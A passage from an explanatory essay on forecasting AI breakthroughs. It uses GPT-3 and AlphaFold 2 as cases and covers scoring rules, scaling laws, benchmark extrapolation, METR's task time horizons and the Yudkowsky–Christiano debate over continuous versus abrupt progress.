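# Could AI breakthroughs on the scale of GPT-3 and AlphaFold be forecast for 2021? The record of predicting AI advances

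## GPT-3, AlphaFold 2 and what it means to forecast a breakthrough

Forecasting AI progress means estimating what AI systems will be able to do, and by when. People have tried it since the field began, mostly without much success. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) suggests this is partly because most forecasters aimed at vague targets such as "machine intelligence" rather than scores that anyone could check. Breakthroughs, meaning results that experts treat as a large step beyond what came before, are especially awkward to forecast. Some observers think they follow from measurable trends, others think nobody can see the largest jumps coming, and others point out that the advances people do predict usually arrive late.

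Two results in 2020 sharpened the disagreement. In May, OpenAI published GPT-3, a program that writes text. In November, DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, showed that its program AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments measure them. By the end of the year, people who follow AI were asking whether 2021 would bring breakthroughs as large.

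### What GPT-3 could do

GPT-3 is a language model, a neural network that OpenAI trained to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection taken mostly from the web. It has 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, compared with 1.5 billion in its predecessor, GPT-2. The training text also grew, from 40 to 570 gigabytes, but the design hardly changed. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3 as using GPT-2's architecture with one modification.

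GPT-3 was new in how people could use it. Before it, getting a language model to do a particular job well usually meant training it further on thousands of labelled examples. With GPT-3, a user could type a few worked examples, add a new case, and get an answer in the same pattern without further training. Brown and colleagues call this few-shot learning, and according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) it was mostly absent in GPT-2. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, GPT-2 scored 4%, while GPT-3 scored 14.6% with no examples and 29.9% with them. That was below the best model trained specially for the test, but on another quiz, TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 71.2% and beat a specially trained system that could look things up.

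The most striking results were in arithmetic. Brown and colleagues trained eight models of different sizes. The second largest, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit sums right only about half the time and three-digit sums less than a tenth of the time. The largest, the full GPT-3, got every two-digit addition right and 80% of the three-digit ones. The team also asked around 80 people per model to tell real short news articles from generated ones. Participants were right 86% of the time when the articles came from a deliberately bad model and 52% of the time with GPT-3; guessing would give 50%. But no model could reverse the letters of a word, and GPT-3 was weak at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

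### What AlphaFold 2 achieved

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does in a cell. Measuring that shape can take years of laboratory work. Finding the sequence of amino acids is comparatively easy, so for half a century biologists have wanted a program that computes the shape from the sequence.

Since 1994, researchers have tracked their progress at CASP (Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction), a contest held every two years. The organisers pick proteins whose structures are not yet public and give teams only the sequences. The teams submit predictions, and assessors compare them with the measured structures without knowing which team made which prediction.

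The main score is GDT, which runs from 0 to 100. As Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) explain in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, it is the average of the percentages of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their proper place when the predicted structure is laid over the measured one. An ångström is a tenth of a nanometre, about the width of an atom. A protein with 60%, 80%, 90% and 100% at those distances would score 82.5. Very roughly, a score of 20 means a random model, 50 means the overall arrangement is right, and above 80 the details start to be correct. Lupas and colleagues put the accuracy of experimental models at 95, while John Moult, who co-founded CASP, puts it at around 90.

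DeepMind's first AlphaFold won in 2018 but gave the best model for only about a third of the proteins. DeepMind announced in *AlphaFold* (2020) that the second version reached a median of 92.4 GDT over all targets in the 2020 round and 87.0 on the hardest. Lupas and colleagues, who helped assess that round, found that on the hardest proteins AlphaFold 2 usually scored above 80 while the next best entry stayed below 60.

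They also ran their own check. For almost a decade their laboratory had held X-ray data on a receptor from a microbe without being able to solve its structure. In August 2020 another assessor remarked that an anonymous group had either nearly solved the folding problem or cheated, so they proposed the receptor as a target, because no solved structure existed to copy. With AlphaFold 2's model they solved the structure readily.

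AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of single protein chains, but not how proteins bind to each other, how they move, or the path by which they fold. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), Mohammed AlQuraishi, who builds such programs, defended the word "solution" for single chains, though he thought reasonable people could disagree and half wished nobody had used it.

### Why people asked about 2021

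GPT-3 seemed to show how to make further advances. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin et al., 2021) reports on a workshop whose participants found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came merely from a larger model and more text. Several expected the trend to continue in much larger models. Six months after GPT-3, AlphaFold 2 showed that a big advance could also come in a science far removed from text.

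People already disagreed about how big a step AlphaFold 2 was on the day it was announced. In the comments on adamShimi (2020), *[Linkpost] AlphaFold*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, one person took the news as a reason to expect advanced AI sooner. Another, johnswentworth, predicted that AlphaFold 2 would make little difference to biology or medicine.

### Three tests of size

GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 share no unit of measurement, so "on the scale of" has no agreed meaning. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that how to evaluate overall AI progress is perhaps the most important and most challenging question in forecasting it. There are at least three ways to evaluate it, and they can give very different assessments of the same result.

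One way to identify a breakthrough is to look for a discontinuity on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score that lets people compare systems over time. This involves extrapolating the past trend in scores and measuring how far above it the new result lands. The research group AI Impacts expresses that gap in years of progress at the old rate. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* classifies a jump of 10 to 100 years as moderate and anything beyond that as large.

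How early a breakthrough came depends heavily on which past trend one extends. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of the Great Eastern, an enormous nineteenth-century steamship. It was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing linearly or exponentially, but 11 to 13 years ahead if they were following the steeper curve that naval records suggest. Estimates for AlphaFold 2 vary in the same way. According to Lupas and colleagues, CASP scores barely moved from the fifth round, in 2002, to the twelfth, in 2016. Then in 2018 the best models for hard targets went from around 40 GDT to over 60. If one extends the flat trend, AlphaFold 2's score of 87 in 2020 came centuries early. If one instead extends the 2018 gain of some 20 points per round, the expected score for 2020 is about 80, which makes AlphaFold 2 less than a year early.

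Whether an advance looks like a jump also depends on what one measures and how finely. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) requires anyone who calls an advance a jump to name the attribute, the benchmark and the time resolution. GPT-3's loss, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the next piece of text, fell almost exactly along the curve that smaller models had traced, but its accuracy on three-digit arithmetic jumped.

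Jumps in progress also don't correspond closely to importance. Grace found that AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that made computer vision researchers take deep learning seriously, was only a few years ahead of a short trend. The Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells 25 miles up, when the previous record was about one mile, but was a poor weapon.

A second test is later influence, meaning who uses the result, who cites it and what prizes it wins. AlphaFold 2 does very well on this test. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that the large majority of methods at the 2024 CASP contained some version of AlphaFold, and that scores for single proteins had stopped rising, probably because they had reached the limit of experimental accuracy. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind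 shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold 2, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* (2025), a review of research that now relies on such predictions.

Influence takes years to measure, and a prize awarded in 2024 comes too late to settle a bet about 2021. The forecast also has to specify which field will be influenced. A count of methods at CASP shows that AlphaFold came to dominate structure prediction, but it cannot settle johnswentworth's forecast, which concerned biology and medicine at large. Even in structure prediction the effect was uneven. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that deep learning was still no better than older methods for RNA, a related kind of molecule.

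The remaining measure is how surprised experts were at the time, which can be observed quickly. In 2018, AlQuraishi expected that scores above 90 for most proteins would take another ten years. When he heard AlphaFold 2's median score, he wrote that he had never expected to see such a rapid scientific advance. A doctoral student had chosen structure prediction as a topic because it looked like years of work. In December 2020, the student wondered on the research blog Blopig about having to change it.

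Yet AlphaFold 2, the most astonishing advance of AlQuraishi's career, came only about eight years earlier than he had expected. Measured against his expectation instead of the trend line, it falls short of what AI Impacts would call even a moderate discontinuity. Surprise also depends on whom one asks, and when. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on GPT-3, Gwern (2020) thought the model had surprised most people, including Gwern, but that researchers at first showed remarkably little interest in it. The test also poses a problem for forecasters, because a result that experts had seen coming would not count.

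### Four different forecasts

Suppose everyone agreed on a measure of size. "I forecast a breakthrough" could still mean any of four things:

- that some breakthrough will come, somewhere in AI;
- which field it will come in;
- what it will be;
- when it will happen.

Forecasting that some field will have a breakthrough is much easier than forecasting which one, though people often confuse the two. Suppose ten fields each have an independent 10% chance of a breakthrough next year. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A forecaster can therefore reasonably expect a breakthrough somewhere while thinking one unlikely in any particular field. Someone who predicted in December 2020 that "something big" would happen in 2021 could turn out to be right without knowing anything about what it would be or where.

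A forecast can also be right about the result but wrong about the date. In 2018 AlQuraishi predicted the right field and result, accurate structures for most proteins, but missed the date by most of a decade. Anyone credited with foreseeing GPT-3 or AlphaFold 2 should have to show which of the four forecasts they made.

### How to score a forecast

A forecast needs resolution criteria, the written rule that decides whether it came true. "Will a team other than DeepMind reach a median of 90 GDT at the next CASP?" very nearly includes such a rule, but "Will 2021 bring a breakthrough on the scale of GPT-3?" does not. However, a precise question covers only what its writer thought to ask. A question in 2019 about Penn Tree Bank, a standard text for testing language models, would have had a clear answer, since GPT-3 cut the best comparable perplexity (loss expressed on another scale, where lower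 is better) from 35.8 to 20.5. But Gwern argued that nothing in such figures would lead anyone to expect what GPT-3 could write.

A forecaster can sensibly start with the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. Grace reports about 0.001 large, clear-cut discontinuities per trend per year. At that rate, someone following a hundred independent AI benchmarks would have roughly a 10% chance of seeing at least one in a given year. That is probably too high, since AI Impacts chose its trends partly because they seemed to contain sudden jumps. The rate also covers only jumps equal to a century or more of progress, so a forecaster who would also count an advance like AlphaFold 2 may need a different one.

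Once outcomes are known, one can check a forecaster's calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% chance, about one in five of them happen. The usual measure of overall accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower scores are better.

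In an invented example, two forecasters assess the same five possible breakthroughs. One gives each a 20% chance, the other gives each a 70% chance, and two of the five happen.

| Probability given to each event | Squared gap, event happens (2 events) | Squared gap, event does not happen (3 events) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | (1.28 + 0.12) / 5 = 0.28 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | (0.18 + 1.47) / 5 = 0.33 |
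| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 / 5 = 0.25 |

The sceptic beats the enthusiast, but both lose to someone who knows nothing and says 50% every time. But five events is a very small sample. If a third event had happened, the enthusiast would have beaten the sceptic, with a score of 0.25 against 0.40.

Calibration alone does not earn a good score either. A forecaster who gave all five events 40%, the share that happened, would get 0.24, hardly better than giving them all 50%. Metaculus, a site where thousands of people post forecasts, notes in discussing its own record that on questions whose true chance lies between 30% and 70%, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can expect a score worse than 0.207. A low score requires giving high probabilities to the events that happen and low ones to those that don't. Giving 80% to the two that happened and 10% to the other three would have scored 0.022.

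The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to forecasts of a quantity, such as a date or a benchmark score. It treats the forecast as a yes-or-no prediction at every possible cut-off ("the value will be at most x") and averages the Brier scores of those predictions. Lower scores are better, and on the AI questions that Metaculus analysed, a forecaster who spread the probability evenly over the permitted range would have scored 0.172.

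## The view that breakthroughs follow from measurable trends

People who think breakthroughs follow from trends claim that progress on a well-chosen measure is steady enough to extrapolate, and that even startling results usually land near the trend line. They rarely claim that they could have described GPT-3 in advance. To make a forecast, they choose a measure of performance and fit a curve relating it to a quantity such as a model's size or the computing power used to train it. They then estimate how much money, hardware and data developers will have, and read the expected performance off the curve.

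### Why progress might be continuous

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2021, gave a general reason to expect steady progress in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". He argued that for almost anything people want to build, a slightly worse version is easier to build. If many groups are trying, one of them will build that version first, and it will be nearly as useful. Competing companies also seldom leave an obvious and profitable improvement unmade for years. So very powerful AI should arrive in a world that somewhat weaker AI has already changed a great deal.

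Christiano made this view testable by predicting that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Human evolution is an awkward case for this view, because human brains closely resemble those of chimpanzees, yet only humans build power stations. In the passages that Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued over, Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build things. A trait that is not being selected for can change abruptly while the selected trait changes slowly. AI developers do aim at usefulness, so on this argument usefulness should rise smoothly.

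Christiano's argument would allow a jump in GPT-3's arithmetic, because OpenAI trained the model to predict text and arithmetic came as a by-product. In a comment titled *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, Christiano said GPT-3 fitted his expectations far better than those of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who holds that smooth inputs can still have abrupt effects. But continuity alone doesn't show when an advance will happen. A smooth curve can be very steep, so a forecaster needs numbers to say anything about 2021.

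### The scaling hypothesis

Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives a reason to look for those numbers in the size of models. The strong form of the hypothesis is that once researchers have a design that works at any size, they need only train larger networks on more data to get more sophisticated behaviour. Gwern attributes a weaker form to DeepMind, which expected to have to invent the parts of an intelligent system one by one, though each part might then improve with size. A forecaster who accepts the strong form mainly has to predict how much developers will spend, while one who accepts the weak form must also predict inventions, for which there is no trend to extrapolate.

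Gwern argues that predicting text can produce something like intelligence because a model picks up the easy regularities first, such as spelling and common phrases, and the errors that remain increasingly involve facts, logic and what people in a story want. These errors are tiny on average. In a sentence where Janelle eats ice cream because "he" or "she" likes sweet things, a model that always chose the right pronoun would beat one that guessed at random by less than 0.02 bits per character, although any reader would notice a wrong pronoun.

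Gwern had not predicted GPT-3 in any detail, but had expected a model of about 100 billion parameters and thought the returns from size were already starting to shrink. Gwern also knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively that GPT-3's new abilities would appear where they did.

### From size to loss

There was, however, a quantitative prediction of GPT-3's loss. In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported on many models they had trained at OpenAI, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. They found that loss followed a power law, which means that multiplying the size by a given factor always multiplies the loss by the same factor. With enough data and training, the law is

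L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076, where N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10¹³.

N is the number of parameters, excluding those that only encode vocabulary and word position. L is the loss in nats per token. A token is a word or piece of a word, and a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. Raising e to the power L gives the perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options that would make the next token as hard to predict.

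Here is the law applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, using their headline sizes:

| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| N_c / N | about 58,700 | about 503 |
| Predicted loss, (N_c / N)^0.076 | 2.30 nats | 1.60 nats |
| Perplexity | about 10 | about 5 |

A model 117 times larger should therefore have a loss about 30% lower. Each doubling of size takes off only about 5%.

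The figure of 1.60 is a little too good for GPT-3, because the formula assumes unlimited text and OpenAI trained the model on 300 billion tokens. Kaplan and colleagues also give a formula that includes the number of tokens, D:

L(N, D) = [(N_c / N)^0.8 + D_c / D]^0.095, where D_c ≈ 5.4 × 10¹³.

With D at 300 billion, the predicted loss rises to 1.73. Gwern arrived at the same number from the curve in the GPT-3 paper that relates loss to computing power. (Gwern's essay describes this as half of GPT-2's loss, but the GPT-2 figure there is in bits and the GPT-3 figure in nats. In nats the loss fell from about 2.3 to 1.73, or by a quarter.)

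This was a success for extrapolation. Brown and colleagues found that the power law continued over another hundredfold increase in computing power, with only small deviations. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* reports that one workshop participant compared the power law's regularity to a law of physics or thermodynamics. Other researchers had noticed that doubling a model's size gained only 1.5% on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, and had concluded that using much more hardware and data was not the way forward. GPT-3 beat the previous best LAMBADA score by 8 percentage points without worked examples and by 18 with them.

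### What the loss figure leaves out

A loss of 1.73 nats is an average over all kinds of text, so nobody could use it to predict that GPT-3 would learn new tasks from a few examples, or which tasks it would learn. Kaplan and colleagues saw this problem before GPT-3 existed and compared loss to economic growth, which can be smooth overall without showing which technologies are behind it.

In a reply to Christiano's comment, Gwern suggested that the smooth curve is the sum of hundreds or thousands of separate jumps and plateaus that average out. If Gwern is right, a smooth loss curve is not evidence that any single ability will develop gradually. Researchers have since argued about "emergent abilities", skills that seem to appear abruptly in larger models.

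Kaplan and colleagues also calculated where the fitted law would break down. Its formulas would contradict each other at around a trillion parameters and 10,000 petaflop/s-days of computing. (One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day.) Past that point, the predicted loss would be lower than a model could reach with the amount of training text it had. They considered the limit many orders of magnitude away, but warned that their estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Four months later OpenAI published GPT-3, which had used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, more than a third of the computing at the estimated limit.

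At the end of 2021, DeepMind's *Scaling Language Models* reported that the company's models from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters lay close to a power law, but that its largest, the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, clearly did not. Either Gopher needed more training or the trend was bending.

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers who got ten times more computing power to make the model about five times larger and use only twice the data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits this advice with leading to large models such as GPT-3. DeepMind's later work on its Chinchilla model implied that size and data should grow in proportion, so that each would roughly triple. The 2020 curve accurately described models trained in the 2020 way, but it underestimated what a given amount of computing power could achieve.

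### From loss to test scores

Few people care about loss itself. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (December 2020), Lukas Finnveden tried to forecast benchmark scores from it, using OpenAI's published results for GPT-3 and seven smaller versions of the model.

Finnveden plotted scores against loss rather than model size. Plotting them against size would have been misleading, because OpenAI trained all eight models on 300 billion tokens, far more than the small ones could use efficiently, which raised their scores for their size. Using loss assumes that two models with the same loss will do about equally well on tests, whether they reached it through size or through data.

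He then put every score on a scale from random guessing to an estimated maximum, sorted the tests into 11 categories and gave each category equal weight. OpenAI's own average had curved sharply upwards at GPT-3, largely because it included ten arithmetic tests, while a typical category had four or five. With equal weights, most of the acceleration disappeared, and GPT-3 scored close to the trend set by the smaller models.

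Finnveden extended the trend by fitting straight lines and S-curves. He preferred the S-curves because scores have to level off near the maximum, but he suspected they would predict progress that was too slow.

He used the scaling laws to work out how much computing each level of loss would need and what it would cost. He estimated that, at 2020 prices, a billion dollars would buy 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations, several hundred times what GPT-3 had used. There seemed to be enough training text for a while. Common Crawl, the public web archive behind most of GPT-3's training data, held nearly a trillion words, and Google had scanned books containing perhaps four trillion more. He cited a forecast that hardware prices would fall tenfold every eight or nine years, though he thought faster progress plausible.

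Finnveden concluded that near-perfect scores would take at least a thousand times more computing, at a cost of about $1 billion. He would have been somewhat surprised if a hundredfold increase had been enough. He thought it more likely than not that 100,000 to a million times more computing would achieve them, which would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion at 2020 prices. Better software might bring that down to $10–100 billion, and cheaper hardware over the next five to ten years to $1–10 billion.

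On this view, someone asking about 2021 should have expected steady gains and no leap, unless a company suddenly spent far more. Finnveden thought GPT-3 was arguably such a case, because OpenAI's spending had jumped without any jump in the curve relating spending to performance. An outsider with a perfect scaling law would therefore still have had to guess that OpenAI was about to train a model a hundred times larger than its last.

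The first good test came in April 2022, when Google published results for PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. In *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”*, Finnveden found that its average score was right on his trend, but PaLM was above the trend on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and below it on question answering and on completing passages. He was cautious about the average because the weighting was arbitrary and he had estimated PaLM's loss from its size and data. Two years of better methods should have lifted PaLM above a trend line drawn through GPT-3, so a score on the line was in a way disappointing.

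Other evidence suggests that averages are the predictable part. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), from the research group Epoch AI, covers models of 36 sizes from 11 families, spanning a 100,000-fold range of computing power. Overall scores on two large collections of tests rose along a fairly smooth S-curve.

AI could master individual tests much sooner than Finnveden's totals suggest. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a short description, GPT-3 scored 79.3% and people score 95.6%. OpenAI reported 95.3% for GPT-4 in March 2023. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, put the cost of training GPT-4 at more than $100 million, probably well short of the $1 billion minimum Finnveden had given for near-perfect scores on all the tests.

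### A forecast for every year to 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher on AI risk, wrote a more vivid forecast in August 2021. His essay "What 2026 looks like" tells the future as a history, which he wrote one year at a time so that each year had to follow from the one before. Enough time has passed to check its main claims.

| Year | What Kokotajlo forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies turn large models into chatbots that people enjoy but intellectuals find shallow | OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 |
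| 2023 | The largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, amid enormous hype | GPT-4 cost over $100 million, and investors poured money into AI |
| 2024 | Companies refine their models instead of training much larger ones; hype fades and growth slows | Refinement did become more important, but growth stayed fast |
| 2025 | AI plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, as well as human experts | Meta's Cicero ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022 |
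| 2025 | Letting models work longer before answering matters more than making them bigger | OpenAI released o1, which does this, in September 2024 |
| 2026 | AI assistants come of age | Programmers now hand agents tasks that would take a person hours |

This is a remarkably good record for an essay written more than a year before ChatGPT. When Kokotajlo predicted the right technology but the wrong date, his date was usually too late, by about three years for Diplomacy. His worst miss in the table was a commercial prediction. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025.

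It is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to trends. Forecasters can extrapolate model sizes and training costs, but predicting chatbots and Diplomacy took judgement about what companies would choose to build, and people who believed just as firmly in scaling judged differently. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written in May 2022, Gwern expected the big companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. Six months later, ChatGPT's release led them to rush to do so. Gwern later called this the essay's most important wrong prediction, and argued that nobody, even inside OpenAI, had realised how popular a somewhat improved model with a convenient web page would be.

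### The length of tasks AI can do

Once models could act as agents, question-and-answer tests captured less of what they could do, and models were already reaching the maximum score on many of these tests. In March 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and began as part of a research centre Christiano founded, published a measure with no maximum score, called the time horizon. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

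METR first has people with relevant skills do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve for the chance of success,

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is exactly one half, so h is the time horizon. Finally, METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. From 2019 to 2024 the horizon doubled about every seven months, although METR noted that the pace might have picked up in 2024.

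Later models improved faster than that line implied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. Doubling every seven months would have given a little over three hours by February 2026, and doubling every four months would have given eight. That month, GPT-5.3-Codex reached six and a half hours and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about twelve. Growth was still roughly exponential, but forecasts based on the long-run slope would have been far too low, and the hint of acceleration in the 2024 data was worth taking seriously.

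These figures are less exact than they look because METR had few tasks long enough to test the best models properly. They also depend on the choice of a 50% success rate. At 80%, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 falls from twelve hours to one hour and ten minutes. A higher threshold lowers the whole trend line but need not change its slope much.

### When the slope changes

METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR judged that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

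A change like this soon outweighs every other uncertainty in an extrapolation. If a hypothetical model's horizon is 12 hours and doubles every four months, it reaches 96 hours after a year, or about two and a half working weeks. If it doubles every two months, it reaches 768 hours, or more than four months of work.

The forecaster can refit the line to recent models only, but that leaves few points, and a short steep stretch may not last. A company might train one unusually large model and then go back to its old pace. Combined growth across companies can also speed up when no single company's growth does. Todd found that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, combined growth moved towards tenfold, even though each company roughly kept to its own trend.

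If AI research assistance is the cause, a straight-line trend is doubtful, because better models speed up the research that produces better models. The doubling time should keep shrinking until something else, such as a shortage of chips, holds progress back. Christiano expected this acceleration, guessing in 2021 that once AI did most of the research, progress would run about twice as fast as before, and that each later doubling would come sooner than the last.

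Forecasters would then need to project how much AI contributes to research, and outsiders have poor data on that. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found the company's staff survey on model use too small and too coarsely worded to show much about overall risk. METR also thought the company's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration. METR had access to internal data for the November assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could accelerate other developers.

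## The view that the largest jumps cannot be seen in advance

When Eliezer Yudkowsky argued with Paul Christiano in the autumn of 2021, he said he would extend an established AI benchmark trend for a few years much as Christiano would. But he doubted that anyone could learn much from such trends about the events people care about. In his view, someone occasionally builds something that works where nothing like it had worked before, and it becomes obvious only afterwards which trend people should have been watching.

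### Precursors that only hindsight picks out

Christiano had argued that a slightly worse version of an invention usually comes first. Yudkowsky answered that this is often true but seldom helps. He pointed out that an hour before physicists in Chicago completed the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction, they had a pile that was not quite large enough. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none was a slower powered aeroplane. A historian can easily identify the precursor, but to recognise it at the time, people would have had to know what it was about to become.

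Yudkowsky's main example from AI was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. He said the program added few new ideas to earlier AI but still broke the trend in how well computers played Go.

Christiano checked this against a chart of Go programs drawn before AlphaGo existed. From 1980 onwards, programs had gained about one stone a year, a stone being the usual unit of handicap in Go. By 2012 they played like strong amateurs. The first AlphaGo, about four years later, was four or five stones better, which is close to the trend. DeepMind's figures put its successor, AlphaGo Zero, about 3,200 points above the 2012 programs on the Elo scale, a rating system for players. At the old rate of about 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years. It took five, which put AlphaGo Zero 11 years ahead of the trend. Christiano lowered this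 figure to account for extra hardware and a flaw in the ratings, and ended at about ten years, up from his initial guess of five or six. AI Impacts would start to call a jump a moderate discontinuity at about ten years.

Yudkowsky suspected that people had come to measure Go strength in stones because stones made past progress look smooth. He could not recall anyone in the field predicting, a year ahead, that AI was about to beat the best Go players, and he had not expected it himself. Although there was a usable trend for the first AlphaGo, superforecasters, people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts, gave it about a 20% chance before its match with Lee, which it won. Yudkowsky had not disagreed with their estimate.

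Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose 1988 book *Mind Children* extended the trend in computing power. Moravec thought a humanlike mind would need 10 trillion operations per second, and expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Yudkowsky considered this a model case of extending a trend correctly but drawing the wrong conclusion from it, because the supercomputers arrived without humanlike minds. Christiano replied that the book had put human-level AI about 40 years away, which by Yudkowsky's own expectations made it one of the better forecasts of its time. He granted that it was odd for the date to depend on the price of a home computer. The forecast can be called a success or a failure depending on whether one uses the 2030 date or the 2010 one, which was roughly Yudkowsky's complaint.

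### When usefulness begins at a threshold

Yudkowsky's second argument is that a smooth improvement can have an abrupt effect. He gave the example of a reactor's multiplication factor, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. A chain reaction can sustain itself only if this factor is at least 1. Suppose a reactor starts with 1,000 neutrons. With a factor of 0.999, about 370 remain after 1,000 generations and none after 10,000. With a factor of 1.001, there are about 2,700 after 1,000 generations and 22 million after 10,000.

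He thought AI products often behave like this. A self-driving car that handles 99% of situations is worth almost nothing on ordinary roads. The first AlphaFold was impressive, but AlphaFold 2 was accurate enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's structure.

Christiano replied that new technologies rarely matter much when they first work. The Wright Flyer had to become far better before it was important, and by then aviation was turning into an industry with many competitors and steadier progress. Nuclear weapons were the most extreme case he could think of, and even they took years and tens of billions of dollars. He expected Codex, OpenAI's new program for writing code, to follow the same pattern, and guessed that it would earn less than $10 million a year at first and then roughly double annually. Yudkowsky would not have been very surprised by either five years of stagnation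 or a massive leap within two years.

Total AI revenue later grew considerably faster than Christiano's guess for coding tools. But it rose steeply over several years, which is closer to his view than to a product suddenly going from no revenue to billions of dollars.

AlphaFold 2 fits Yudkowsky's argument better. Christiano guessed that its value was small but admitted that he knew little about the field. It did cross a threshold for at least one laboratory, because Lupas and colleagues could determine their receptor's structure only with AlphaFold 2's model.

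People can still foresee a jump that depends on a threshold if they know where the threshold is. Protein researchers knew roughly what score would match laboratory accuracy, so they only had to forecast when a program would reach it. For text, nobody knew how accurately a model had to predict to be useful.

### Which method will continue the trend

Even a trend that holds may depend on an invention that nobody has made yet. Gwern, who took Yudkowsky's side on this point, used Go as an example. Before AlphaGo, programs had improved through tree search, which tries out many continuations of a game. That approach had stalled, and in 2021 programs that relied on it alone were still far weaker than human champions. Someone who extrapolated the trend in 2014 would have been right only because DeepMind added neural networks.

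Yudkowsky thought such inventions tend to come from places where few people are looking. The Wright brothers' workshop accounted for a tiny part of all spending on transport. Bitcoin had no predecessor with 95% of its ideas and a tenth as many transactions.

Christiano drew the opposite lesson. If jumps happen where little money has gone, they should become rarer as investment grows, because competitors will already have found the easy improvements. He thought AlphaGo was a jump because a large laboratory had entered a field of lone programmers. He also thought individual inventions mattered less than people supposed. He estimated that the older LSTM design for language models, with continued small fixes, would trail the transformer, the design behind GPT-3, by a factor of only about three.

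AlphaFold 2 is mixed evidence for Christiano's view. Protein researchers had been competing openly since 1994, so the field was not neglected, but most of them had far fewer resources than DeepMind. His prediction about Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI, turned out worse. He expected rivals to reduce its lead and its shares to do less well than those of other companies exposed to AI. For this reason, he had moved most of his Nvidia money into other chip companies over the previous year, and they rose 50% while Nvidia rose 70%. In 2024 Nvidia became the most valuable company in the world, an example of competition failing to close a gap quickly even when everyone can see the profits.

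### What a text-prediction score did not reveal

Another participant then posted a chart of language models' scores on Penn Treebank. It showed GPT-3 as a jump of one or two years, which the participant did not find very impressive.

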